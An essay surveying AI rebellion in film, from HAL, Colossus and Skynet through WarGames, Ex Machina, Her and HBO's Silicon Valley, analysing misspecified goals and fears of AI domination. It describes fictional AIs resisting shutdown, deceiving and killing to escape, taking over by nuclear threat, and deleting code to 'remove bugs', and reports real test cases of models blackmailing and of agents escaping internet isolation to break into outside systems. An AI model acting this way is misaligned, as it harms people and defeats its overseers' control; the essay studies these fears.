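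Dennett also objects to the claim that HAL can't make mistakes. The "H" in its name stands for "heuristically", and a heuristic is a shortcut that saves a computer from checking every possibility, at some risk of missing the right answer. A machine that depends on such shortcuts may be extremely reliable, but it can't be infallible. The people who presented HAL as incapable of error therefore share responsibility for what happened when it erred. In the 1965 draft, Mission Control already knows about such errors and tells Bowman not to worry too much, because this type of "obsessional error" is "not unknown" in the latest 9000 computers.

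Humans regain control in *2001* after HAL has killed four of the crew. Bowman can stop HAL because its power depends on hardware that he can reach and take apart by hand. He then continues the mission alone, as HAL had intended to do.

### HAL as a warning about real AI

Rojas, writing for the entertainment site Den of Geek on 1 October 2026, argues that HAL is a more useful warning than Skynet, the military computer network that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. In his view, the idea of a machine that decides humans are its enemy distracts people from the more likely danger of a badly specified goal. He gives the example of a passenger who asks to reach the airport as quickly as possible. A human driver already knows not to steal a car or run anyone over, but nobody could list every such exception for a machine. HAL also does terrible things without hating anyone. Greenbaum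 (2026), in *The '60s Vision Of AI Vs. The Reality In 2026*, agrees, and compares HAL to AI models that resorted to blackmail in tests.

The argument depends on accepting Clarke's explanation, and even then HAL is an awkward example of a machine that "doesn't understand us", as the article's subtitle puts it. HAL understands the astronauts very well. It lip-reads their private conversation and knows exactly what Bowman wants when he asks it to open the doors. Rojas recognises that HAL's problem is conflicting instructions, and he distinguishes these from unclear ones. HAL fails to grasp how much each order matters. Any human officer would know that Mission Control would rather lose the secret than the crew. In that sense HAL's goal is misspecified, but clearer wording would not have helped, because both orders were clear. HAL needed a rule about which order to drop, or someone it was allowed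 to tell about the conflict.

Rojas also finds a parallel in an incident of July 2026, when models from the AI company OpenAI got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet during cybersecurity tests. They broke into outside systems, including those of the company Hugging Face. According to Rojas, OpenAI's investigation found that some agents gave up on tasks they apparently could not solve, while others tried increasingly risky methods. The incident supports his general point that a machine can do damage without hostility. It supports the comparison with HAL less well, because the agents were persisting with a task despite restrictions, whereas HAL was trying to reconcile two duties.

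HAL and Skynet are also more alike than the article's title suggests. In Rojas's summary, Skynet attacks after frightened people try to shut it down, and HAL starts killing after it learns of a similar plan.

A more serious objection is that the film encourages viewers to see HAL as a person with a will, despite Clarke's explanation. An Associated Press guide to AI films on the website of WTOP, a Washington radio station, mentions the "disquieting calm" of HAL's voice and describes it as "maliciously eliminating the astronauts". Walsh (2020), in *2001*, an article for an Australian film museum, calls Douglas Rain's performance as HAL "deeply unsettling". Kubrick had first cast Martin Balsam, but thought he sounded too colloquially American and preferred Rain's "bland" accent. The calm voice reveals little about motive, since HAL could sound calm either because it feels no anger or because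 it is hiding it. HAL's pleading during the shutdown is harder to hear as mere output. Abrams notes that the film shows events through HAL's eye, and quotes a critic who thinks audiences feel more for HAL than for any of the humans.

Kubrick's own comments support these viewers' reading of the film. He wrote in a 1966 draft that HAL was "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure", and he told Gelmis that he wanted people to imagine sharing a planet with such machines. In the film, Bowman is more cautious. He tells the interviewer that HAL acts as if it has emotions because its makers programmed it to, so that it would be easier to talk to, and that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real.

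The objection weakens Rojas's case as an account of what audiences take from *2001*, because many viewers may remember a cold-blooded killer and never think about the orders HAL was given. But it does not show that HAL wants to rule, since a person who kills out of fear of dying need not want power over anyone.

The production letters Abrams found show the same uncertainty about what HAL is. Kubrick worried that IBM, which was giving the film technical help, might feel swindled when it learned that a main theme was "a psychotic computer". His assistant told IBM that HAL would cause human deaths. He reported that the company had no objection as long as the film did not link IBM's name to the "equipment failure".

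## Colossus and Skynet: defence computers that take command

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government builds a computer to control the nuclear weapons of the United States and its allies. Colossus sits deep inside the Rocky Mountains, with its own reactor and a radioactive moat to keep people out. The President calls it the perfect defence system. The moat would stop a Soviet saboteur, but it also stops the computer's makers from getting in to take it apart as Bowman did HAL.

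Skynet, the computer network in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), also controls America's nuclear weapons. Both machines fire them, Colossus to make people obey and Skynet to exterminate humanity.

### Colossus imposes peace

The film follows a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones. Colossus at first does its job better than anyone expected. In its first message, it warns that "there is another system" and gives the coordinates of Guardian, a Soviet defence computer that the CIA had failed to identify. Colossus asks for a link to Guardian, and both governments agree. The two machines start by exchanging simple multiplication and are soon using mathematics that no human can follow.

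The President and the Soviet leader become alarmed and cut the link. The machines demand that they restore it, and when the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at a Siberian oil field and Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas. The leaders hurriedly restore the link. Colossus intercepts the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys the oil field and a nearby town.

After that the machines rule by threat. They order Soviet agents to kill Guardian's creator, threatening to hit Moscow with a missile if the agents refuse, and they put Charles Forbin, Colossus's designer, under constant surveillance. When programmers try to overload Colossus with a doctored test, it has them shot and names their replacements. Meanwhile, the two governments start replacing the missiles' triggers with fakes. Colossus pretends not to notice, then detonates two missiles, killing thousands of people as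 a warning not to interfere. In a worldwide broadcast it offers mankind "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead".

Colossus says that it has prevented war, as its makers designed it to do. If that is right, its goal was misspecified, much like that of the robots in Williamson's "With Folded Hands". Its makers wanted peace on American terms with Americans in charge, but they gave it a goal that any peace would satisfy. Killing everyone would also prevent war, so the "peace of unburied death" that Colossus threatens would satisfy the order as well as the "peace of plenty and content" that it offers.

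By the end, though, Colossus seems to value its rule for more than preventing war. It tells Forbin that freedom is an illusion, that people are better off ruled by a machine than by one another, and that in time they will love it. It plans to build a bigger computer complex on Crete and remove the island's 500,000 inhabitants, who would lose their homes whatever its motive. The plot doesn't settle whether Colossus still regards all this as a means to lasting peace or has come to want power for itself.

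Most of the blame falls on the leaders. In the novel, the President is eager to be rid of responsibility for nuclear weapons, while Forbin has doubts. In the film, both governments also lie about the first missiles, with the Americans announcing that a test went wrong and the Soviets blaming a meteorite for the loss of the town. Nobody regains control, and although Forbin answers "Never!" to the prediction that people will love Colossus, he has no plan left.

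### Two accounts of why Skynet attacks

In *The Terminator*, Kyle Reese explains why Skynet turned on people. He is a soldier whom the human resistance sends back from 2029 to protect Sarah Connor, the future mother of its leader, from a cyborg that Skynet has sent to kill her. In his speech, which Shmoop's *Machines and Technology* reprints, he says the military hooked its new defence computers into everything and trusted them to run it all. The system then "saw all people as a threat. Not just the ones on the other side", and chose extermination in a microsecond. Reese introduces part of this with "They say", so he is passing on what others have told him.

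In *Terminator 2*, a reprogrammed cyborg gives a different account. Cyberdyne Systems becomes the military's largest computer supplier, and stealth bombers fitted with its computers fly perfectly without crews. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet, which takes over strategic defence on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When the people in charge panic and try to switch it off, Skynet launches missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies in the United States.

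In *The Terminator*, Skynet becomes intelligent, judges people dangerous and attacks without provocation, so the only remedy would have been never to build it. In *Terminator 2*, it acts in self-preservation after people make the first hostile move by trying to switch it off. From HAL's point of view, the astronauts do the same when they discuss disconnecting it. The second film's version allows other remedies, such as a switch that works or a machine that doesn't mind being switched off. The two accounts describe different dangers, but they are compatible, because people who can switch Skynet off are a threat to it.

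Viewers easily confuse *The Terminator* (1984) with its sequel. In the personal newsletter *I Remember When Terminator Was Just a Movie*, Barsh (2026) retells the plot of the first film but includes the 1997 date and the attempted shutdown from the second.

Self-preservation explains Skynet's first missiles better than it explains the next three decades, when Skynet builds machines to hunt the survivors and forces some people to work for it. Any survivor might one day destroy it, and the resistance does eventually defeat it. But Skynet could also have used its missiles to bargain for its safety, as Colossus does to get its link restored, and it never tries. Whatever started the war, Skynet wants to dominate people by the time it sets out to exterminate them.

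The first film barely addresses who is at fault. The second has a human culprit, Miles Dyson, a Cyberdyne engineer developing a new processor from the remains of the first film's cyborg. Sarah Connor shoots and wounds him but can't bring herself to kill him, and later berates him for what he is making. SlashFilm's *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History* recommends the scene to the head of every AI company and calls the film a rebuke to "tech-obsessed megalomaniacs". Dyson hardly fits that description. He doesn't know what his work will lead to, and when he finds out, he helps to destroy it and dies in the attempt. The politicians and officers who would have put Skynet in command face no consequences.

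People do regain control in the first film's future, but only after the war has killed most of them. *Terminator 2* ends with the chip and the research destroyed and the future open. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), that victory has prevented Skynet, but people build another AI, Legion, for cyberwarfare, and it turns on them instead.

### Ruling people and exterminating them

Colossus dominates people by acting as their guardian, while Skynet sets out to exterminate them. Colossus needs living subjects because it claims to rule for their benefit and because threats only work on people who still have something to lose. Its killings are punishments or demonstrations, and people can avoid them by obeying. Obeying Skynet may delay a prisoner's death, but nothing people do will persuade it to end the war.

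Someone who had lived through one world war and expected another might willingly accept rule by Colossus, which promises an end to war and a new age for humankind. Asimov's Machines raise the same question of whether to accept a computer's rule, but they make no threats. Nobody has a comparable reason to welcome Skynet. A person who says they are afraid of AI "taking over" could have either future in mind, and could fear one without fearing the other.

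### Why people hand over command

Both plots begin with a human decision to connect a computer to weapons, without which it could not threaten the world. The films use the logic of nuclear deterrence to explain why sensible people would do this.

A country deters an attack by convincing its enemy that it will strike back. The enemy may doubt this if an officer might hesitate or if the first missiles might kill everyone with the authority to respond. A computer that retaliates automatically removes those doubts, but it must also be hard to disable, or the enemy will disable it before attacking. This creates two dangers. An officer's hesitation might stop a war that begins with a false alarm, and automatic retaliation removes that chance. And if enemies can't switch the computer off, its owners may not be able to either. Colossus is impossible to overthrow because of the same features that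 make it a convincing deterrent.

American commanders faced this pressure too. Lawrence Lasker, who co-wrote *WarGames*, toured the headquarters of NORAD, which watches for missile attacks on North America, and talked to its commander, General James Hartinger. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls Hartinger complaining that the Defense Department kept pushing him to take humans out of the loop to make the system faster. Hartinger mentioned false alarms and said he slept well because he knew he was in charge. Lasker was recalling a conversation from some forty years earlier, but the argument for speed is still current. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* attributes the military's interest in AI weapons mainly to speed, and quotes a senior Pentagon official who said in late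 2023 that AI "improves our decision advantage".

### The Cold War reading

All this suggests the films may be more about nuclear weapons than computers. On this reading, the machine stands for a retaliation system that people built, that runs faster than they can think, and that their leaders may be unable to stop once it starts. EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)* connects Skynet with the spread of computers in the mid-1980s and with President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against Soviet missiles. Shmoop makes a similar connection and notes that people built the system behind the Terminator for "defense".

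Several plot details make more sense as comments on the Cold War than as predictions about AI. Colossus and Guardian cooperate almost at once, though their governments never have. Once the missiles are launched, neither leader can call his own back, and the Siberian town is destroyed even though both now want to save it. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet doesn't need enough missiles to destroy America, because it can rely on Russia to retaliate with a counterattack that human planners prepared years earlier. A viewer could find all of this frightening without believing that a computer will ever become conscious.

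The threat from film computers grew from one spaceship, with HAL, to the whole world, with Colossus. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, describes this as a shift from wanting to dominate a spaceship to wanting to dominate the world, although HAL had no wish to dominate its ship. Nuclear weapons made the larger threat plausible, since they gave a single machine a way to threaten everyone at once.

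The Cold War reading works less well for Skynet's later history. When *Terminator 2* came out in 1991, the Cold War was almost over, and the young John Connor asks in the film why Skynet would attack the Russians when they are now friends. Studios kept making Terminator films for decades. Although the Cold War explains how Skynet got its missiles, it doesn't explain why people who barely remember the Soviet Union still talk about Skynet.

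*Colossus* fits the Cold War reading best, but few people saw it at the time. It cost about $2 million and took roughly $309,000 in the cinemas that *Variety* tracked. Its small audience makes it weak evidence of what the public feared in 1970. But that doesn't prove that audiences were unafraid of automated war, because the film opened in New York without publicity.

### *WarGames* and President Reagan

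*WarGames* (1983) was a box-office hit and had a traceable effect on government. In the film, the military gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles because too many of the men who launch them refused to turn their keys in a drill. David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased video games, dials into this computer by accident and starts a round of "Global Thermonuclear War". The computer can't tell the game from reality and tries to win it with real missiles. It stops after working through every possible war and finding that nobody wins.

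The computer has no wish to dominate anyone, so this is another case of a misspecified goal. *Falken's Maze* (Grasso, 2016) argues that the film expressed anxieties Americans already had about the Cold War escalating under Reagan and the Soviet old guard.

The break-in in *WarGames* was realistic because the writers had expert help. *Dark Territory*, Kaplan's history of cyber warfare, describes the writers' visit to Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a networked computer. They asked whether an outsider could reach NORAD's computer by telephone. Ware told them the system was supposed to be closed, but some officers left a way in so they could work from home at weekends.

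Lasker's parents had been friends of the Reagans, and he arranged for the President to see the film. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was there, told MEL Magazine that the room went quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" He understood her to mean a nuclear disaster that began with a computer malfunction.

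On 8 June, at a White House meeting about a new nuclear missile and arms talks, Reagan put down his notes and recounted the plot to his advisers and sixteen members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Kaplan takes the question to be whether someone could break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who dealt with the National Security Agency (NSA). A week later Vessey told Reagan, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

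According to Kaplan, Reagan's question led to fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings, which ended with Reagan signing National Security Decision Directive 145 on 17 September 1984. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), as the directive is titled, warns that foreign nations were already exploiting weaknesses in electronic systems and that terrorists and criminals could do the same. It orders agencies to secure any system that handles classified information, creates committees to oversee the work, and gives the director of the NSA a leading role. Congress later cut back the NSA's powers over civilian computers.

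CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) contains an early draft of the directive and a cover note dated 7 September 1983. The note says a working group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after Reagan asked his question, to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. It reports that adding computers had greatly widened the policy's scope and that the NSA's role was controversial. It doesn't mention *WarGames*. Officials may have added computers because of Reagan's question, or they may have been planning to do so anyway, since Ware and others had been raising the problem for sixteen years. The film did at least prompt Reagan to ask about the problem in front of people who were responsible for answering him.

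The film also affected Congress and the press. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal laws against hacking. The scholar Stephanie Schulte, cited in Electronic Book Review, found that every major American news organisation asked officials whether the film's plot could happen. She calls the reaction a "media panic".

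But the fear that reached policy was about hackers. The released text of the directive, which omits at least one paragraph, treats computers as things to protect from intruders and doesn't discuss computers that launch weapons or make decisions without people. David Scott Lewis, the hacker on whom the writers partly based Lightman, claims that both superpowers put more humans in the loop after Reagan saw the film, but the directive doesn't support his claim. Weinberg denies that films shaped Reagan's views on nuclear weapons at all, although he thinks *WarGames* strengthened Reagan's commitment to getting rid of them. The best-documented case of such a film influencing a government is therefore weak evidence about fear of AI domination.

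### Skynet as shorthand for dangerous AI

Reason's *The Terminator* (2024) says Skynet has long been synonymous with AI for people who know their popular culture. The name is useful as shorthand for a whole argument. Barsh uses it this way when he jokes that people heard Reese's warning about the defence network and treated it as a good idea that needed better branding.

Cameron has encouraged the comparison. In 2023 he told the Canadian broadcaster CTV News that he had warned people in 1984 and they hadn't listened, and that the use of AI in weapons was the biggest danger. In 2025 he told *Rolling Stone* that an apocalypse like the one in his films was still possible if governments combined AI with weapons systems, including nuclear ones. His warning is mainly about the decision to hand command to a machine, and it would apply even if the machine had no feelings about people. The image of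 the Terminator may bring something else to mind, and researchers have tested in experiments whether talk of "killer robots" changes opinions about such weapons.

Some writers on AI risk think the image has damaged their case. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a think-tank report, Eden (2016) complains that many press articles carry a picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face. He thinks these articles have led critics to attack film plots as if they were the scientific argument, and even to attribute those plots to authors who reject them. Critics may then believe that showing a robot uprising to be absurd also shows AI to be safe.

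Eden defends an argument about machines that are indifferent to people. A builder who drains a pond to use the land kills the frogs, though he has nothing against them. A very capable AI could likewise harm people while pursuing an unrelated goal. Eden thinks people expect machines to hate them because of an anthropomorphic bias, a habit of assuming that a machine will suddenly acquire human traits that nobody gave it.

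This criticism is fair to the popular image of Skynet, a metal skeleton with a gun, but less fair to the films' own explanations. Reese says Skynet saw people as a threat, and the cyborg in *Terminator 2* says it was responding to an attempt to shut it down. Neither mentions hatred. Eden himself notes that some theorists expect self-preservation to emerge in advanced AI without anyone programming it, which is close to what happens to Skynet in 1997. The films depart further from the serious argument when Skynet then spends decades hunting down survivors.

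Colossus would have been a better illustration of a misspecified goal than Skynet, but far more people have seen *The Terminator*. Colossus has no grudge against people, it explains its reasons, and every step it takes follows from an order its makers were proud of.

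## Ex Machina and Her: machines that want to leave

Colossus wants to govern people, and Skynet wants to get rid of them. The machines in two films of the 2010s mainly want to leave, and neither shows any wish to rule. Ava, the robot in Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), deceives one man and kills another to escape a locked house. Samantha, the operating system in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), leaves her user after a loving goodbye.

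### How Ava gets out

Caleb Smith, a programmer at the search-engine company Blue Book, wins a staff contest to spend a week with its chief executive, Nathan Bateman, on a remote estate. He signs an agreement that gives Nathan unlimited access to his data. Nathan introduces Ava, a robot with a woman's face and a partly transparent body, and asks Caleb to judge whether she is conscious. In the Turing test, a judge talks to a hidden machine and tries to tell whether it is human. Nathan thinks Ava is past that stage. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *Ex Machina (2014)*, he says the real test is to show Caleb that she is a robot and see whether he still feels she is conscious.

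Until Caleb arrives, Ava has never met anyone except Nathan, who keeps her shut in her rooms. She tells Caleb she would like to stand at a busy city crossing and watch people. She can cause power cuts that disable Nathan's cameras, and during one she warns Caleb that Nathan is a liar. Caleb later finds footage of earlier female robots that Nathan also held captive. One of them, Jade, pounds on a door until her arms splinter, as The Daily Dot recounts. Caleb also learns that Nathan plans to wipe Ava's memory and upgrade her. Caleb promises to help her escape and secretly reprogrammes the doors to open in a power cut.

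Nathan then reveals that he chose Caleb for his emotional profile, and that the real test was whether Ava could get him to help her escape. When she cuts the power again, the doors open. She attacks Nathan, who breaks off her forearm. Kyoko, a silent servant who is also a robot, stabs him in the back, and Ava kills him. She asks Caleb to wait, covers herself in artificial skin from the older robots, and leaves through a door that locks behind her, trapping Caleb inside. She boards the helicopter that was meant to take him home, and the film ends with her at the crossing.

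### How much captivity explains

Captivity easily explains why Ava kills Nathan. He is her jailer, he intends to erase her, and he has just broken her arm. Oscar Isaac, who plays Nathan, says in SlashFilm's *Alex Garland And Oscar Isaac Explain And Dissect The Ending* that Ava acts to survive and is not a villain. Her captivity also explains most of her deception, because the only person she can ask for help is Caleb, an employee of Nathan's who has come to examine her.

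Ava's first reason to escape seems to be her captivity, and the prospect of being replaced gives her another. She cuts the power and warns Caleb about Nathan before Caleb tells her about the upgrade, although according to Scientific American she seems to know that failing the test would mean the end of her. Passing might not have saved her either, since Garland told SlashFilm that Nathan would have been thinking, "I can do one better than this machine." Jade's attempt to break out suggests that earlier robots also wanted to leave, and Isaac believes Nathan had found that any self-aware machine he built would want to.

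Ava's treatment of Caleb is harder to excuse. By the time she locks him in, Nathan is dead, nobody is about to erase her, and Caleb has taken a serious risk for her. She may still see him as a danger, because he knows what she is and could tell people. She also has no reason to think he will let her go, since in Isaac's view Caleb hoped to marry her. Caleb had himself planned to leave Nathan locked in the house. But the film never shows Ava weighing any of this. Charles Rubin points out in The New Atlantis that the ending leaves open whether Caleb can escape.

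### The case that Ava is indifferent

On a rival reading, Ava has nothing against Caleb but has no further use for him. Metavert's *Ex Machina* takes this furthest, suggesting that she may not be conscious at all and that her behaviour may come from an optimisation process that settled on escape as a goal and emotional manipulation as the means. The Daily Dot describes a milder version, in which Ava's only function is to learn, and she learns how to leave the house because she can't learn any more inside it. In both versions, Caleb is like the frogs in Eden's pond, which die because a builder wants the land.

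The original script gave this reading more support. It switched to Ava's point of view when she speaks to the helicopter pilot, showing facial-recognition patterns moving around his face and reducing his speech to pulses of noise. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher who advised on the film, recalls in Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017) that the script called her view of the world "utterly alien". *Ghosting In The Shell* (2021) cites the passage to dispute Garland's own interpretation of Ava. It argues that even her drawing of Caleb, the most humanlike thing she does, would then come from an inner experience that people can't understand.

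Garland filmed the shot but cut it. In Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending*, he explains that many viewers already took Ava for "a cold bad robot doing cold bad things", and he thought the shot would encourage that reading. He wanted people to sympathise with a sentient being whom others treat unreasonably. He also dislikes the idea that she has no empathy. He says she may feel it for Kyoko, and that someone who has no empathy for you may have it for others. The film offers little evidence for this, since Ava only glances at Kyoko's body on her way out.

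Garland has a better argument that Ava is conscious. Near the end she smiles when she is alone, and Bleeding Cool's *Ex Machina Director Shares His Take on the Film's Ending* quotes him as saying that this is his answer to the film's central question. Nobody is there to deceive, so the smile can't be part of an act. This counts against the theory that Ava is an unconscious optimiser, but it doesn't show that she cares about Caleb, because a conscious person can also be indifferent to someone. Either caution or indifference would explain why she locks him in, and the film rules out neither.

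### Why Samantha leaves

In *Her*, a lonely man called Theodore Twombly writes personal letters for people who can't write their own. He is about to be divorced when he buys an operating system that adapts to its user. It names itself Samantha, and the two fall in love. She collects his best letters into a book and finds a publisher.

One day Samantha briefly goes offline, and Theodore panics. She returns and explains that she and other systems have upgraded themselves to run without matter. She also reveals that she is talking to thousands of other people and is in love with hundreds of them. Soon afterwards, all the operating systems leave to explore what the film note by Mapping Contemporary Cinema calls "superior forms of consciousness". Samantha can't explain to Theodore where she is going, because he wouldn't understand.

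Samantha wants to go on growing. She has no grievance against Theodore, who neither mistreats her nor threatens to switch her off, and she insists that loving others makes her love him more. The film doesn't blame anyone for her departure. If it criticises anyone, it is Theodore, whose wife accuses him of being unable to handle real human emotions. Nobody in the film tries to regain control of the systems.

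*Her* barely counts as a rebellion story, since its AI systems only stop serving the people who bought them. Some scholars still group it with *Ex Machina*. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a review of academic research, reports that these scholars describe Ava and Samantha as "feminist robots" who start out as a male fantasy of the ideal woman and then seek independence by leaving the man or killing him.

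Jonze was reluctant to discuss his film as a story about machines. "It's not about technology," he says in Roger's Movie Nation's *Spike Jonze Solves Loneliness with Technology in Her* (2013), before conceding that it obviously is, "Just not to me." He told NPR that he was mostly trying to understand relationships and himself in them. Grantland's *Spike Jonze Would Like You to Know ‘Her’ Is NOT About Technology* finds it a little naive to insist that the film has nothing to say about technology and society. The objection is fair, because viewers can take a warning from a film whose director didn't intend one. But Jonze's account explains why the plot has no villain and why Samantha leaves Theodore much as a person might leave a partner they have outgrown.

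In *Her*, Theodore treats Samantha well and she leaves anyway. This suggests that captivity doesn't fully explain why Ava leaves in *Ex Machina*, where every robot is Nathan's prisoner. The film has no free robot to compare her with. If Nathan had been kinder, he might have survived but still lost Ava. Two fictional characters can't show what a real machine would want, but they help distinguish the fear that a machine will take revenge for cruelty from the fear that it will leave however well people treat it.

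### Being deceived, and being no longer needed

The fear of deception in *Ex Machina* fits Cave and Dihal's pairing of gratification and alienation. A machine has to know what someone wants to satisfy him, and that knowledge can also help it deceive him. According to Conscious Entities' *Ex Machina* (2015), Caleb is a naive orphan with no girlfriend, and Nathan designed Ava's appearance to match the pornography Caleb had looked for online. In Isaac's account, Ava can interpret any slight change of expression and knows when someone is lying. Caleb has no such insight into her, so he couldn't tell real affection from a good imitation.

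Nathan's test makes the problem worse. It measures how Caleb feels about Ava, so she can pass it by influencing his feelings. Shanahan admires the idea and calls it the "Garland test". He notes that Caleb never reasons his way to the conclusion that Ava is conscious, but gradually starts treating her as if she were. People usually come to treat one another as conscious in the same way, and it works well enough when the other party isn't choosing every word for its effect. Rubin sees Caleb's mistake as an old human problem of telling appearance from reality. Ava makes it harder because she knows much more about him than he knows about her.

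*Her* also begins with an AI that gratifies its user. Sight & Sound (2014) remarks on how irresistible a system like Samantha would be and how acutely the film observes loneliness. In TechRadar's *Him and Her*, Jonze says people used to have a whole support system and "now we have our iPhone." Up to this point the danger is alienation, because Theodore may stop needing other people.

The ending of *Her* introduces the fear of no longer being needed. This is closest to obsolescence, the fear paired with ease, although Theodore keeps his job and loses only his place in Samantha's life, because she has outgrown him. But the loss also reduces his alienation. He writes to his former wife in his own voice for once, then goes up to the roof with his friend Amy, whose operating system has also left, and they watch the sunrise together.

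### A warning about Ava or about Nathan

"I'm with Ava," Garland says in Scene Creek's *Alex Garland Talks Allegiances and A.I. in Ex Machina*, describing her as a creature in a glass box with a predatory, frightening jailer. In *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina’s questions*, Robinson (2015) asked him where a horror film left room for hope. He answered that "the horror is with people" and that AIs might turn out more reasonable than we are. He compares AIs to children, since parents hope their children will outlive them.

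Nathan, like most AI scientists in film, is a man. *Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023) draws on 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that had earned a lot of money or won prizes. Of these, 142 featured AI, and 86 of those showed or mentioned at least one AI scientist or engineer. Only nine of the 116 AI scientists and engineers in these films (8%) were female, compared with 22% of AI professionals in real life. The earliest of the nine appeared in 1997, in an Austin Powers comedy. The count includes robots, aliens and whole companies, and one of the nine is a corporation led by a female emoji. Among the 95 individual humans, 7 were women, a similar share.

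The study classed 38 of the 116 as geniuses, 37 of them male, so the lone male genius is a recurring figure but not the usual one. In 32 of the films a corporation makes the AI, and in ten of those no individual scientist is in charge. In 19 films a male creator builds a humanlike AI to fulfil a personal desire, such as replacing someone he has lost or making an ideal lover. Stephen Cave told the University of Cambridge that technologists such as Elon Musk have deliberately modelled their public image on film geniuses like Iron Man.

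These figures don't show whether films blame the people who make AI. Iron Man is a genius and a hero, while Nathan is a villain because of how he uses his position. Caleb remarks that creating a conscious machine would belong to "the history of gods", which Nathan soon misremembers as "You're not a man, you're God." Cave and colleagues argue that Nathan's wealth and genius free him from ordinary social constraints, and that his isolated home lets him abuse Caleb and the robots, some of whom he forces to have sex with him. They also point out that he programmes his AIs with data that Blue Book collected illegally. A viewer could come away fearing unsupervised rich men and thinking Ava was right to escape.

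Critics find fault with Nathan but disagree about what is wrong with his project. According to *Robotic Pollocks in the Age of Amazon*, Rubin sees an allegory about programmers whose biases leave them insensitive to ethical concerns, while Jack Halberstam celebrates a justified revolt against men's desire to control reproduction. The film may share some of Nathan's fault. A New Statesman interviewer complained to Garland that it objectifies Ava in order to criticise men who do the same, since its women appear fully naked while its men keep their trousers on.

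The experiment would be dangerous even with a better man in charge. Garland told SlashFilm that Nathan had set out to build machines "until they outsmart me", and that someone who is being outsmarted doesn't know it at the time. Nathan can therefore succeed only by losing control, and may not notice until it is too late to stop the machine. Decent treatment might have given Ava less reason to kill him, but the experiment would still have had this flaw. Isaac also wonders whether Ava will feel empathy for some people and not others, as humans do, or decide that all of humanity is in her way, but the film ends before she has to choose.

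## HBO's Silicon Valley: an AI that is dangerous without wanting power

Unlike Nathan, who sets out to build a conscious machine, the programmers in HBO's comedy *Silicon Valley* (2014–2019) only want software that works and, in most cases, makes them rich. Their start-up, Pied Piper, starts with a data-compression algorithm by its anxious founder, Richard Hendricks. By the last season, it is building PiperNet, a new internet that runs on people's phones and is supposed to keep their data private.

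### Fiona and Roko's basilisk

The series has one robot in a position like Ava's. In season 5, the investors Laurie and Monica force Richard into a partnership with the AI company Eklow, as SpoilerTV's *Silicon Valley* (2018) recounts. Eklow's robot, Fiona, unnerves Richard so much that he looks for somewhere to work where she can't watch him. He then exposes her creator, Ariel, for sexually abusing her. According to AIPT's *Silicon Valley S5 E6*, the police arrest Ariel for stealing machine oil, not for the abuse.

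Laurie takes over Eklow, decides the company isn't worth keeping, and has Fiona cut up for spare parts. The A.V. Club calls Fiona a robot who was becoming human and fell victim to a human who is more like a robot. Fiona has much the same grievance as Ava, but here the people destroy the machine. In *‘Silicon Valley,’ Season 5, Episode 6*, Morrow thinks the episode judges its humans most harshly, because Fiona seems to want the emotional connection they reject.

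The series expresses fear of an AI ruler through Gilfoyle, an engineer at Pied Piper, who is at first terrified of working with Eklow. He changes his mind because of Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from the internet forum LessWrong. It imagines a future all-powerful AI that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help create it. The threat is supposed to give people a reason to start helping now.

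Gilfoyle decides to be a "helpful idiot". TheWrap's *‘Silicon Valley’ Fact Check* describes a scene in which he asks Richard for an email confirming his help, so that the machines will have proof. TheWrap compares his reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a sensible bet because believers give up little and unbelievers risk endless punishment. The comparison also shows a weakness in his reasoning, because a different AI might punish the people who helped. Gilfoyle seems about half serious. He is afraid enough to want a written record, but he keeps developing his own AI, which causes the trouble in season 6.

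### Cheap hamburgers and code without bugs

Gilfoyle's program, Son of Anton, is a neural network, so its behaviour depends on numbers set during training and not on rules that a programmer wrote. It begins as a chatbot that can pass for human and becomes much more capable at the start of season 6, when it gains Richard's compression technology.

In the sixth episode, "RussFest", Pied Piper's engineers are working in shifts to get PiperNet ready for a festival that the billionaire Russ Hanneman is holding in the Nevada desert. Short of time, Gilfoyle gives Son of Anton two chores. Morrow describes the results in *AI can get you hamburgers, thousands of them if you’re not careful*. Both are what one would expect from a misspecified goal.

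| | Lunch | Debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Find cheap hamburgers for the office | Remove the bugs from some pieces of code |
| Likely measure | Price per hamburger | Number of bugs left |
| Result | A delivery of 4,000 pounds of raw beef patties | No code, and therefore no bugs |
| Left unsaid | The food should be cooked, and there should be enough for one lunch | The software should still do its job |

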